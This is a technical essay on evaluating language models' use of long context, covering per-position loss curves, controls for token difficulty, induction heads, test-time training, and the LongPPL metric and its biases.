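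They then gave the attention-free model a memory by continuing to train it while it read the test text. After each token, the model's weights changed slightly to make that token more likely, so information about earlier tokens accumulated in the weights. When they had trained the initial weights for this purpose, the loss fell over the 128 positions and came close to that of the full-attention transformer. With initial weights from ordinary training, the updates helped only slightly.

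Tandon and colleagues take the falling loss as a sign that the model uses more context to predict the next token. The fixed one-token model is the natural control for that claim, because its loss should also fall if later tokens are easier in themselves. They plot this model's loss at each of the 128 positions and compare it with the other models' losses, but they don't discuss whether it rises or falls with position.

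They do describe the slope for a variant that updates its weights only after every 16 tokens. During the first 16 tokens, this variant predicts each token from only the one before it, using fixed weights, and its loss rose with position. Tandon and colleagues explain that it misses more and more of the context. This explains why the variant falls further behind a model with memory, but not why its own loss rises. Apart from the first token, which it predicts from a start marker, the variant has the same amount of information at every position. Its average loss can change only if the pairs of neighbouring tokens change, so the rise suggests that pairs a little further into the sequence were harder to predict.

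Their explanation does hold for later groups of 16 tokens. The weights contain information about the text before the group, and that information becomes less useful as the model moves further into the group.

This is weak evidence on difficulty, since 16 tokens is a short stretch and Tandon and colleagues don't give the size of the rise. They also don't specify where the test sequences began in this experiment, which matters. In sequences cut from arbitrary places, the mix of token pairs should be about the same at every position, so a one-token predictor's curve should be flat after the first token. Running the fixed model on sequences that start where documents start would measure the slope over all 128 positions with little compute.

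### Random tokens followed by an exact repeat

We never know the ideal loss for natural text, but an evaluator can generate data whose difficulty is known exactly. The evaluator draws n tokens independently, with every token type equally likely, and then appends an exact copy of the sequence.

During the first pass, earlier tokens say nothing about the next one. If there are V token types and a predictor gives type v the probability q_v, its expected loss is

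−(1/V) Σ ln q_v ≥ ln V

with equality only when every q_v is 1/V. For the 50,257 types in GPT-2's vocabulary, the minimum is 10.82 nats, whatever the position and however much context the predictor has.

A language model's loss will probably start above this minimum, because the model initially predicts ordinary text. The loss may then fall as the model adapts to the random tokens by spreading its probability more evenly. The ideal loss doesn't change during the first pass, so any fall in the average curve there reflects a fall in misfit.

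In the second pass, each token is the same as the one exactly n places back. A predictor whose context is shorter than n tokens still can't average below 10.82 nats, because those tokens are independent of the one it has to predict. A model with a longer context can find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, as attention heads called induction heads do, so its loss can approach zero.

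A few tokens will remain hard to predict. The text doesn't mark where the repeat begins, so a model that isn't given n can't predict the first repeated token. Some token types will also occur twice in the first pass by chance. With n = 500, we should expect about 2.5 such pairs, and matching the last two tokens instead of one distinguishes the two occurrences in nearly every case.

Suppose the average loss in the second pass is 0.1 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 on the correct token. Token difficulty can't explain the drop, because the tokens are the same in both passes. A decrease in misfit could lower the loss only to 10.82 nats, so at least 10.72 nats of the drop per token must come from using text n or more places back. To control for position, the evaluator can replace the copy with new random tokens. The loss on these should stay at or above 10.82 nats. Each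 trial needs a newly drawn sequence, since a published one might be in the model's training data.

A low loss on the repeat proves that the model can retrieve exact tokens from n places back, and raising n shows how far back it can do this. A low loss is weak evidence of how much the model gains from distant context in ordinary text, which seldom repeats long passages word for word. Even when a name recurs, the model can often guess it from nearby words. A model could copy random tokens perfectly from 5,000 places back and still gain almost nothing, on average, from text that far back in a novel.

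Failing the test doesn't show that a model ignores distant text, either. Each random token carries 15.6 bits, so reproducing 1,000 of them requires storing about 2 kilobytes exactly. A recurrent model with a small memory might be unable to do this but still remember a document's subject and vocabulary well enough to lower its loss thousands of tokens later.

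## Comparing models and checkpoints at the same positions

Scoring the same articles with a trigram model and GPT-2 is one example of a more general control. When two models predict the same tokens from the same context, the text alone can't explain why one model's loss falls further. The models can differ in design or size, or they can be checkpoints of one model, saved at different points in its training.

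### The difference of differences

For models A and B, and for positions a and b with a smaller than b, the quantity to compute is

D = [L_A(a) − L_A(b)] − [L_B(a) − L_B(b)]

D is how much A's loss falls between positions a and b, minus how much B's falls. It also equals the amount by which A's loss is lower than B's at position b, minus the same difference at position a. If A's loss is 0.1 nats lower than B's at position 50 and 0.3 nats lower at position 500, D is 0.2 nats.

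As with the ordinary, grown and looped models in the first section, both models share the same ideal loss, so only misfit remains:

D = [m_A(a) − m_A(b)] − [m_B(a) − m_B(b)]

The cancellation removes any change in the ideal loss, whether it comes from easier tokens or from more context. D therefore can't show how much either model gains from context. It is about zero whether both models use distant text very well or both ignore it.

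Subtracting one model's loss from the other's on each token also reduces noise, because both models tend to find the same tokens hard. Suppose each model's token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, and the correlation between the two models' losses is 0.95. The difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.95 nats, so the average gap between the models is about three times as precise as either model's average loss. Subtracting token by token works only if the models share a tokenizer. Otherwise, the evaluator has to compare losses per byte.

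The weakness of D is that a stronger model may do better on some kinds of token regardless of context. Suppose neither model uses distant text, and both have a loss of 2.0 nats on common words, but on rare words A has a loss of 5.0 and B has 6.0. If rare words make up 10% of the text at position 50 and 20% at position 500, the mean losses are as follows.

| | Position 50 | Position 500 |
|---|---|---|
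| Model A | 2.30 | 2.60 |
| Model B | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| A's lead | 0.10 | 0.20 |

D is 0.10 nats only because A has learned more rare words, and more of them occur at position 500. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that A uses the additional 450 tokens better.

The evaluator can catch this mistake with truncation, by also scoring the tokens at position 500 with only 50 tokens visible. Both models' losses stay the same, so neither has any context gain. Rolled text avoids the problem because every position has the same share of rare words.

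### Transformers and LSTMs on the same text

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean either learning a specific task from a few examples in the prompt or the general fall in loss at later positions. Olsson and colleagues make this distinction and trace the second meaning to Kaplan and colleagues, who measured the loss at each position of a 1,024-token input.

For a model of fixed size, the loss was roughly proportional to i^−α, where i is the position and α is a constant. Larger models had a larger α, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that these models recognize patterns more quickly. Increasing the model's size lowered the loss steadily at every position except the first, where there is no context.

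Where in a document the test sequences began isn't specified, so it is hard to say how much of any single loss curve comes from token difficulty. Models can still be compared with each other, because they are all tested on the same sequences.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of parameters, trained on the same dataset with the same context length. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of the input but couldn't match them on later tokens.

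The transformers and LSTMs had equal losses on early tokens. If the transformers were simply better at predicting text, they should have been ahead from the start. More likely, the LSTMs made worse use of the longer context, which also fits the flat curves of the newer recurrent models that Lin and colleagues tested. Later tokens could instead be of a kind that transformers predict better at any context length, but nothing in the results suggests this.

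Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the loss at each position while a single model trained. The model learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones. Comparing checkpoints rules out token difficulty as the cause of the change in loss, because the test text stays the same during training.

### The jump between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens

To study this change, Olsson and colleagues reduced each curve to a single score, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens (positions 49 and 499, counting from 0). By the 50th token, a reader has usually worked out the language and type of document, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token input. They describe the choice of positions as somewhat arbitrary.

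"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calculated the score for 34 transformers at snapshots saved throughout training. The smallest models had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the score stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. It then rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. In the large models, this rise happened only about 1 or 2% of the way through training.

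If A is a snapshot from after the jump and B is one from before it, D is at least 0.25 nats. The early snapshots also suggest a limit on how much of the final 0.4 nats comes from easier text. Their loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token, so they behaved somewhat like the short-context predictors in the previous section. If the 500th token were 0.3 nats easier than the 50th even for a model that ignores distant text, their loss should have fallen by about that much between the two positions. It might have fallen by less, though, because an undertrained model may not yet be able to use what makes the later text easier.

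The models may also have improved during this window on some kind of token that happens to be more common later in documents. Comparing snapshots can't exclude this possibility, which is the same weakness D has. Olsson and colleagues also have evidence from the induction heads mentioned in the previous section. These copying heads formed during the same window as the jump.

An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form an induction head. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token. An induction head attends to tokens that *follow* an earlier copy of the current token, so each token's key must contain information about the preceding token. A head in an earlier layer must supply that information. One-layer models can't do this, and their score never rose much.

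To test whether this was the reason, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key:

kⱼ becomes σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here each head learns its own α, which is unrelated to the exponent above, and σ(α) is always between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models could form induction heads, and their score rose. In two-layer models, the jump came earlier. If the models were simply getting better at some kind of late token, it is not obvious why the change would have these effects.

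As the first section mentioned, removing most of the other heads from small models raised the score. Removing induction heads greatly reduced it, and in models with only attention layers, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the score. The score can fall only if the loss on the 500th token rises by more than the loss on the 50th. We would expect removing a head that copies earlier text to have this effect, since the 500th token has more text to copy from.

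There are no such removal experiments for the full-scale models. Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for those models correlational, and they suggest that other heads combining information across layers may form in the same window and matter more. But an evaluator who only wants to know whether late predictions depend on earlier text doesn't need to know which heads are responsible.

The exact timing may be less general than the jump itself. Most of the models were trained on the same data in the same order. A separate set of small models trained only on books also showed the jump, so it isn't specific to one dataset, but other data or training settings could change when it happens.

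### The same score for small and large models

After the jump, the score was nearly the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. If the score measured how well a model uses context, the two would be about equally good at it.

The larger models had a lower loss at every position, but most of the gap appeared within the first ten tokens. After that, it stayed roughly constant, even narrowing slightly in the middle of the input. The result doesn't depend on the choice of positions 50 and 500. Olsson and colleagues also compared the last token of an 8,192-token input with tokens at various earlier positions, and the drops in loss still differed only slightly between models.

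This is compatible with the larger α that Kaplan and colleagues found for larger models, because α measures the proportional fall in loss and the score measures the fall in nats. Suppose a small model's loss goes from 4.0 nats at position 50 to 3.6 at position 500, and a large model's goes from 2.5 to 2.1. Both fall by 0.4 nats, yet α is 0.046 for the small model and 0.076 for the large one. A claim about "steeper" curves is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator says which measure it refers to. A fall in nats is usually easier to interpret, because a given fall always multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token by the same factor.

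A score that starts at the 50th token also leaves out how a model uses the first 49. Kaplan and colleagues reported that larger models had no consistent advantage on the first token. If the same is true of the models that Olsson and colleagues tested, the larger ones do better only once they have some context, and D between positions 0 and 10 would be large.

This doesn't necessarily mean that large models are better at finding information in the text. After "The capital of Mongolia is", a model can predict the next word from that handful of tokens only if it learned the answer in training, however well it processes them. The larger model's advantage depends on both the context and its stored knowledge, and comparing losses by position can't show how much each contributes.

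Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same fall of 0.4 nats is probably harder for a large model to achieve. A large model can already predict many of the easy tokens from general knowledge, so the improvement from earlier text has to come from more difficult ones. They still find the near-constant score strange and don't claim to explain it fully.

### Poor predictions at the start of the input

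As described in the first section, Kaplan and colleagues found that modestly sized models trained on 8-token inputs could predict very early tokens better than their largest model trained on 1,024-token inputs.

Training on long inputs puts little weight on predictions at the start of the input. The first eight positions contribute only 0.8% of the loss terms in a 1,024-token input, but all of them in an 8-token input. Suppose a change to the model would lower the loss by 0.1 nats at each of the first eight positions and raise it by 0.001 nats at each of the other 1,016. The decreases total 0.8 nats and the increases total 1.016, so training on 1,024-token inputs would work against the change, while training on 8-token inputs would favour it.

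The amount of training on early positions may also matter. Most of the training runs used batches of about 524,000 tokens, which is 512 inputs of 1,024 tokens or 65,536 inputs of 8. If the short-input models used batches of the same size, they trained on 128 times as many input beginnings at each step.

The first section suggested using a stronger model to reveal misfit. With several models scored on the same tokens and context, this gives a lower bound at each position:

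m_A(i) ≥ L_A(i) − (the lowest loss of any model at position i)

The model with the lowest loss at position i may have high loss at other positions. A model with an 8-token context is useless for judging another model at position 500, but its loss at position 5 can show that the other model fits that position poorly.

For example, suppose a large model's loss falls from 5.2 nats at position 5 to 2.7 at position 500, and a short-input model has a loss of 5.0 at position 5. At least 0.2 nats of the large model's 2.5-nat drop then comes from its misfit at position 5, unless it has as much misfit at position 500. To check for misfit at position 500, the evaluator needs a strong reference model at that position. If the reference model's loss there is below 2.7, the large model has misfit there too, which reduces its measured drop.

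A later experiment suggests that this kind of misfit can extend much further into an input.

### Test-time training at 32K and 128K

The previous section described a toy model by Tandon and colleagues that keeps training while it reads. Their full-size version, TTT-E2E, is a transformer with 3 billion parameters in which each attention layer looks back at most 8,000 tokens. About every 1,000 tokens, it updates some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers to predict those tokens better.

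Tandon and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary transformer of the same size, whose attention covers the whole input. They first trained both models on web pages in 8,000-token inputs. Then they trained separate versions on books for each longer context length and measured the loss at each position on held-out books.

With inputs of both 32K and 128K tokens, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than the full-attention model at every position. Most of its average advantage came from earlier tokens, and the gap was small near the end of the input. The full-attention model's loss therefore fell further between the early and late positions, so ranking the two models by that drop would put it first despite its higher loss.

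TTT-E2E was already ahead before position 1,000, when it hadn't yet made any updates. Tandon and colleagues say that up to that point the two models perform the same computation and differ only in their weights. TTT-E2E does have extra layers that stay fixed during updates. But when the team switched off all updates in a 760-million-parameter version, its loss was 2.825 nats, against 2.827 for the ordinary transformer, so the extra layers made almost no difference.

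Both models see the same text before position 1,000, so the full-attention model's higher loss there means it predicts less well from that text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its weights have to work for every position in a long input, which limits how well they can do at any one position. TTT-E2E's initial weights only have to work for the first group of tokens, because the model updates them before the next group. This could also explain why the 8-token models did so well.

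The results at the two lengths support this explanation. The 128K curves look like stretched versions of the 32K curves. The gap is small at position 32,000 when the input ends there, but it closes much later when the input is 128,000 tokens long. An ideal predictor at position 32,000 has the same information in both cases, since it can't see what comes next. The point where the gap closes therefore seems to depend on the models' training length as well as on how much earlier text is available. However, the curves for the two lengths come from different models, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

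Early misfit is probably not the only reason for the full-attention model's steeper curve, because this model is also much better at recalling details. Tandon and colleagues hid a short string in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the models to retrieve it. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Hidden item | Full attention | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-key | 99% | 6% |
| Number | 86% | 5% |
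| Long random identifier | 64% | 3% |

Better recall could help the full-attention model catch up late in a book, for example when a minor character returns after a long absence. Its steeper curve may come from both poor early predictions and better recall, and the losses by position don't show how much each contributes.

Some of the early misfit may also come from too little training. At small training budgets, TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention shrank as the models grew or trained on more text. Tandon and colleagues note that transformers tend to do worse than recurrent models with too little training. Beyond about 760 million parameters or 48 billion training tokens, the advantage was roughly stable, so more training may not remove all of it.

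### Bayes risk and approximation loss

The split into ideal loss and misfit has a standard form in machine learning. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, call the ideal loss "Bayes risk" and the misfit "approximation loss", and use the split to study how context length affects a model.

Let P be the true probability of the next token given the last l tokens, and let Q be the probability that the model gives it from the same l tokens. The model's average loss is the average of −ln Q. Adding and subtracting ln P gives

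average of (−ln Q) = average of (−ln P) + average of ln(P/Q)

The Bayes risk is the average of −ln P, the loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities given only l tokens. The approximation loss is the average of ln(P/Q), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Although ln(P/Q) can be negative on a single token, its average is zero if the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise.

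Suppose that after some context, the next token is "the" with probability 0.8 and "a" with probability 0.2, and a model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The model's average loss is −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.592 nats. The Bayes risk is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500 nats, so the approximation loss is 0.092 nats.

At each token position, h is the Bayes risk and m is the approximation loss, which measures how far the model's predictions diverge from the true probabilities. D compares four of these divergences, so it can be large because late predictions are close to the true probabilities or because early ones are far from them.

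Shi and colleagues argue that approximation loss rises with context length because the correct prediction depends on more information and is harder to learn. This would flatten a model's loss curve, whereas the early misfit in the previous two experiments makes it steeper.

Their best evidence comes from small six-layer transformers that they trained on between 200 million and 750 million tokens of web text. For each amount of training data, validation loss was lowest at an intermediate context length and rose beyond it. The best length increased with the amount of data. Bayes risk can't rise when a predictor gets more context, so the rise in validation loss must come from approximation loss.

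Their evidence is weaker for a model that has finished training. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about a long collection of paragraphs and varied how much of it the model could attend to. Accuracy rose at first, then fell once the model could attend to more than about 6,000 tokens. But accuracy on questions can fall even if the model's next-token loss keeps improving.

One of Shi and colleagues' own measurements also implies the opposite, that a model's approximation loss can fall as the context grows from very short to somewhat longer. RecurrentGemma-9B, a recurrent model, had a much higher loss than two transformers at a few very short context lengths. Shi and colleagues left out three of these points when fitting a line, and they conclude that the model approximates the ideal predictor poorly at those lengths.

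They also built an artificial task for which the Bayes risk is known exactly. The model is given some of 60 random bits and must predict whether two particular bits differ. Unless it is given both, it can do no better than guessing, which gives a loss of ln 2. Tasks that depend on nearby bits are more common, so the Bayes risk falls gradually as more bits become visible.

| Visible bits | Model's loss | Bayes risk | Approximation loss |
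|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.4648 | 0.4643 | 0.0005 |
| 25 | 0.3119 | 0.3116 | 0.0003 |
| 35 | 0.1867 | 0.1864 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 0.0613 | 0.0612 | 0.0001 |

Here the approximation loss is tiny at every context length, so almost all of the fall in the model's loss is context gain. Shi and colleagues hid a random number of bits in half of the training examples, so the model trained on short contexts as well as long ones. The result fits the view that early misfit comes from how a model is trained, though the task is far simpler than predicting text.

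For natural text, misfit could be high at the start of an input, fall as the model reaches the lengths it handles best, and rise again far into the input, so we can't tell in advance whether misfit makes a loss curve too steep or too flat.

### A steeper curve that is worse at every position

The following invented numbers show how much the ranking of two models can depend on early misfit.

| Position | Ideal loss | Model A | Model B | A's misfit | B's misfit |
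|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 2.50 | 2.65 | 2.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Model A's loss falls by 0.45 nats between positions 50 and 500, and B's falls by 0.35, so D is 0.10 in A's favour. A also improves more between 500 and 5,000. Yet A's loss is higher than B's at every position, and its drop is larger only because its loss is so high at early positions.

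Both models also have larger drops than the ideal predictor, whose loss falls by only 0.30 nats between positions 50 and 500. A model's drop can therefore exceed the most that any predictor could gain from the additional text. With real data, the ideal predictor's loss is unknown, so an evaluator who sees only the drops can't tell when this happens.

Plotting both curves, or reporting both losses at each position alongside D, helps show whether A's loss drops more only because it started higher. If A is worse than B everywhere but the gap narrows, A's poor fit at early positions is a plausible explanation. If the models start level and A then pulls ahead, as the transformers did against the LSTMs, a worse start can't explain A's larger drop. The evidence is even stronger if A starts behind and later overtakes B, because a bad start could explain the gap closing but not A taking the lead.

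When two models have different losses early in the context, an evaluator with saved checkpoints can sometimes find a pair whose early losses match. In the example, an earlier checkpoint of B might have a loss of 3.10 at position 50, the same as A. If its loss at position 500 is 2.75, A's is 0.10 nats lower. But this compares A with a less trained version of B, and Kaplan and colleagues found that models learn long-range patterns late in training. The checkpoint's loss at position 500 may be higher only because it hasn't learned those patterns yet.

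## Which tokens gain from distant text, and what the average hides

The small average gains from distant text can come from large gains on a few tokens. If a longer context lowers the loss by 3 nats on 1.4% of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, the average falls by only 0.014 × 3 = 0.042 nats.

The average would also fall by 0.042 nats if every token's loss fell by 0.042. Hu and colleagues counted how many tokens improved in their books, and attribute the gains to a large number of tokens. But this count treats a token whose loss falls by 0.001 nats the same as one whose loss falls by 5.

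In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on government reports of about 32,000 tokens, once with all the earlier text visible and once with a local context of 4,096 tokens. With the full context, the loss on 1.42% of tokens fell by more than 2 nats, to below 2 nats. These tokens alone lower the average loss by at least 0.028 nats. For comparison, going from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of context lowered Yi's average loss on books by about 0.05 nats. The models and texts differ, but one or two percent of tokens could plausibly account for a large part of such a gain.

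The average also hides that distant text made predictions worse on another 25.2% of tokens. Llama predicted these tokens fairly well with the full text but would have done better with only the local context.

### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed LongPPL, a metric that separately scores the tokens that need distant text. They first tested Yi-6B on LongEval, where a model has to find a named line in a long prompt and repeat the number it contains. Most of the answer restates the question, and only the number requires distant text. As the prompt grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 48%. Its loss on the number rose from 0.40 to 0.73 nats, while its loss on the other tokens rose only from 0.77 to 0.81.

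Ordinary text has no marked answers, so LongPPL uses a reference model to find the tokens worth scoring.

1. Run the reference model with the full text visible and store its loss on every token.
2. Run it again with a local context. Fang and colleagues used a sliding window that gave each token at least 4,096 tokens of context.
3. Keep a token if the full text lowers its loss by more than 2 nats and its loss with the full text is below 2. The full text must therefore make the correct token at least 7.4 times as probable and raise its probability above 0.135.
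4. Run the model under evaluation with the full text, average its loss over the selected tokens and take the exponential.

If K is the set of selected tokens and ℓₜ is the evaluated model's loss on token t with the full text, then

LongPPL = exp[(1/|K|) Σ ℓₜ], with the sum over the tokens in K

When the two models have different tokenizers, the evaluator matches the selected tokens by the stretch of text they cover.

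The limit on the full-text loss removes tokens that gain a lot but remain nearly unpredictable. For example, a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 gains 2.3 nats but still has a loss of 6.9. On LongEval, the gain alone separated the numbers from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and adding the limit raised this to 98.2%. On ordinary text, LongPPL's correlation with benchmark scores almost disappeared when Fang and colleagues dropped the limit. Changing either threshold from 2 to 1 had a much smaller effect.

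Qiao and colleagues used the same thresholds on 10,000 reports and selected 4.66 million of 327.5 million tokens. The number selected per report ranged from 6 to 7,127. Because they averaged over tokens rather than reports, one report can have more than 1,000 times the weight of another. This is another reason to resample whole reports when computing a confidence interval.

### What goes wrong when tokens are chosen by their gain

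A token's measured gain includes noise from sources such as the details of one model's training and where the evaluator cuts the context. Suppose distant text gives no real gain on any token, but this noise spreads the measured gains in a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1 nat. About 2.3% of tokens would still pass a threshold of 2 nats, and their average measured gain would be 2.4 nats. If the evaluator measured those tokens again with another model whose noise was unrelated, their average gain would be zero.

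Researchers can use a reference model to choose the tokens, but that model's own gains on them exaggerate the effect. Measuring the gains with a second model reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar errors.

Fang and colleagues also used each of nine models as its own reference. Eight of the nine scores fell between 1.64 and 1.75. With a separate reference, Qwen2-72B, the nine scores ranged from 1.99 to 3.47. When a model is its own reference, the test contains only tokens that it already predicts well, so even a poor model gets a good score.

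A separate reference might still favour models that resemble it, because they probably gain on the same tokens, but the published scores for two models of similar size show the opposite.

| Reference model | LongPPL of Mistral-7B | LongPPL of Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 2.48 | 2.66 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.10 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.11 | 2.16 |

Mistral-7B ranks above Qwen2-7B when the reference is a Qwen model, but below it when the reference is a Mistral model. It isn't clear why, but the choice of reference can reverse a ranking, so an evaluator should try several references before claiming that one model beats another.

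Fresh data helps when the claim is about a kind of token. An evaluator who notices large gains on surnames in 50 reports could write down a rule, such as "surnames that last appeared more than 4,096 tokens ago", and then apply it to reports that weren't used to choose it. The rule doesn't depend on the loss, so no token is selected because its gain happened to be large by chance.

LongPPL also has a bias that comes from the text itself, which neither remedy fixes. It keeps the places where distant text pointed to the right token and discards those where distant text pointed to the wrong one, like the "Potter" that followed "Mrs" in the first section. Suppose that distant text suggests a surname at 100 places, and the surname appears at 60 of them. A calibrated model gives the surname a probability of 0.60 every time, an overconfident model gives it 0.95, and both assign the remaining probability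 to the only alternative. The calibrated model is better over all 100 places, with an average loss of 0.67 nats against 1.23. But the overconfident model scores better on the 60 places where the surname appears, with 0.05 nats against 0.51, so evaluators should always report the average loss over all tokens next to LongPPL.

LongPPL also doesn't measure the evaluated model's context gain. Suppose two models each have a loss of 0.5 nats on a selected name. Without the distant text, one would have a loss of 3.0 and the other only 1.0, because it knew the name from training. LongPPL gives them the same score. Measuring their losses on the selected tokens again with the context truncated would show the difference.

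### Longer training and hybrid models

Qiao and colleagues used LongPPL to study what happens when developers take a model trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens and continue training it on inputs of 32,768. They trained models of five sizes, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters, and found that the average loss on the selected tokens followed a sum of power laws:

ln(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B/S^β + G/D^γ + C

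N is the number of parameters outside the token embeddings, S is the number of tokens in the short-input stage, D is the number in the long-input stage, and the other symbols are fitted constants. A fit to the four smaller sizes predicted the largest model's values with an average error of 0.66% over a run of about 100 billion long-input tokens. The fitted C is negative, so the formula would eventually predict a negative loss, which is impossible. Qiao and colleagues treat the formula as a description of the range they tested.

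LongPPL can also fall because a model gets better at predicting text in general. As a control, they tracked the loss on the 25.2% of tokens that were predicted better with only local context. That loss fell too, but the loss on the LongPPL tokens fell 3.35 times as fast early in the run and 2.22 times as fast at the end. Uniform general improvement can't explain that difference. But the two groups may contain different kinds of words, and models may get better at predicting some kinds faster even without distant text. Running the trained models on the LongPPL tokens with only local context would distinguish these explanations.

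*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* compares an ordinary transformer with six hybrids, in which every other layer uses a mechanism that takes less compute. These layers attend only to the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens in three of the hybrids and are recurrent in the other three. All seven designs had nearly the same loss on web pages. Early in training, their LongPPL on government reports differed widely, and the hybrid with the 2,048-token window did clearly worse than the others. These differences shrank as training continued.

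The web pages averaged about 500 tokens, too short to contain any distant text, so we can't conclude that the selected tokens revealed a difference that the average had hidden. To find out what averaging hides, we would have to compare LongPPL with the average loss on the same government reports.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the hybrids use distant text. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens at test time raised LongPPL sharply, while limiting the other layers, which use less compute, hardly changed it. The restriction might disturb the model somewhat, but the contrast suggests that the full-attention layers do most of the distant retrieval. The paper attributes the 2,048-token hybrid's slow start to its other layers, which already provide most of the useful context and so leave the full-attention layers with less pressure to learn retrieval.

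### Does lower loss mean better work on long documents?

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between perplexity and long-text understanding, and suggested that perplexity may reflect only how well a model predicts from nearby text. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) cites a finding by Levy and colleagues that perplexity and long-range reasoning can be negatively correlated.

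*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), however, credits Lu and colleagues with restoring perplexity as a useful guide to long-context performance, in a study that compared different ways of extending the same base model's context. The survey gives LongPPL as further support. Fang and colleagues measured LongPPL and ordinary perplexity for nine open models on 50 government reports, then correlated each measure with the models' scores on LongBench, LongEval and RULER. LongBench includes question answering and summarization, while the other two use artificial tasks, mostly retrieval. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good guide has a correlation close to −1.

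| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Perplexity on repeated phrases | −0.44 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only nine models. If we treat the models as independent, the 95% interval for the −0.96 correlation runs from about −0.99 to −0.82, so the correlation is strong even at the weaker end. The interval for the −0.18 correlation runs from about −0.75 to 0.55, which is too wide to establish that ordinary perplexity is useless.

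The comparison may also be biased against ordinary perplexity. The four models with the highest perplexities (Phi-3, Qwen1.5, Yi and Qwen2) have larger vocabularies than the other five, so each of their tokens usually covers more text and has a higher loss. Measuring loss per byte would correct for this.

Even with that correction, ordinary perplexity would still reflect many differences besides the use of context. The nine models' average losses span 0.39 nats, while much longer contexts lowered the loss on Hu and colleagues' books by only about 0.1 nats. Differences in training data or size can easily outweigh an effect that small. Comparing versions of one base model removes much of this variation, which may be why Lu and colleagues found a clearer relation.

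Even among similar models, loss doesn't always predict long-context ability. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) examines how seemingly minor architectural choices affect how well a model can later be extended to long inputs. It finds that neither the loss in initial training nor the loss in long-context training correlated well with long-context ability.

Part of the gap comes from how tasks turn probabilities into scores. A model can assign much more probability to the correct answer than before and still rank another answer first. A task may also require several correct steps in a row, so its score can stay near zero while each step improves.

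Changing how a model is trained provides stronger evidence than correlations across finished models. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long books, giving extra weight to tokens that the model predicted better with distant text. After 200 steps, the model's LongEval accuracy was 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary training, and its RULER score was 49.7, compared with 42.7. Its LongBench score rose less, from 26.9 to 28.2. Learning to predict these tokens better therefore seems to help a model find things in long inputs, with a smaller benefit for more realistic tasks.

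The hybrid study has a similar pattern. In its hybrid with a 128-token window, removing explicit position information from the full-attention layers lowered LongPPL but barely changed the loss on web pages. In the 0.66-billion-parameter version, the change raised the average score on RULER's retrieval tasks from 65.9 to 82.3, but the LongBench score only from 17.5 to 19.0.

Improvements in LongPPL don't always last through further training. Qiao and colleagues found that averaging the weights of the last four checkpoints lowered LongPPL from 2.31 to 2.24 and raised the RULER score from 44.3 to 45.5. After fine-tuning on 4.2 billion tokens, the average score on four other long-context benchmarks was 27.8 with averaging and 28.0 without it. Each starting point was fine-tuned only once, so these results show just that any remaining advantage was too small to detect. Longer training on long inputs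 had a more lasting effect. For the averaged checkpoints, the average benchmark score after the same fine-tuning rose from 26.5 to 30.0 as the long-input stage grew from about 8 billion to 99 billion tokens.

### Copying a name, recognizing a topic and combining facts

Distant text can help a model in very different ways. In a government report, a model might copy an agency's name from 10,000 tokens earlier. It might assign higher probability to legal vocabulary throughout because the report is about sanctions. Or it might calculate a programme's end date from a start date in one chapter and a duration in another.

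Copying, topic recognition and combining facts all lower the loss, and a position curve can't be used to distinguish them. The average falls by 0.042 nats whether copying lowers the loss by 3 nats on 1.4% of tokens, topic recognition lowers it by 0.042 nats on every token, or combining facts lowers it by 4.2 nats on 1% of tokens.

LongPPL would miss the topic recognition in this example because no token gains more than 2 nats. It can include tokens that require combining facts, but only if the reference model can combine them. This probably biases the metric towards copying, which most reference models do well.

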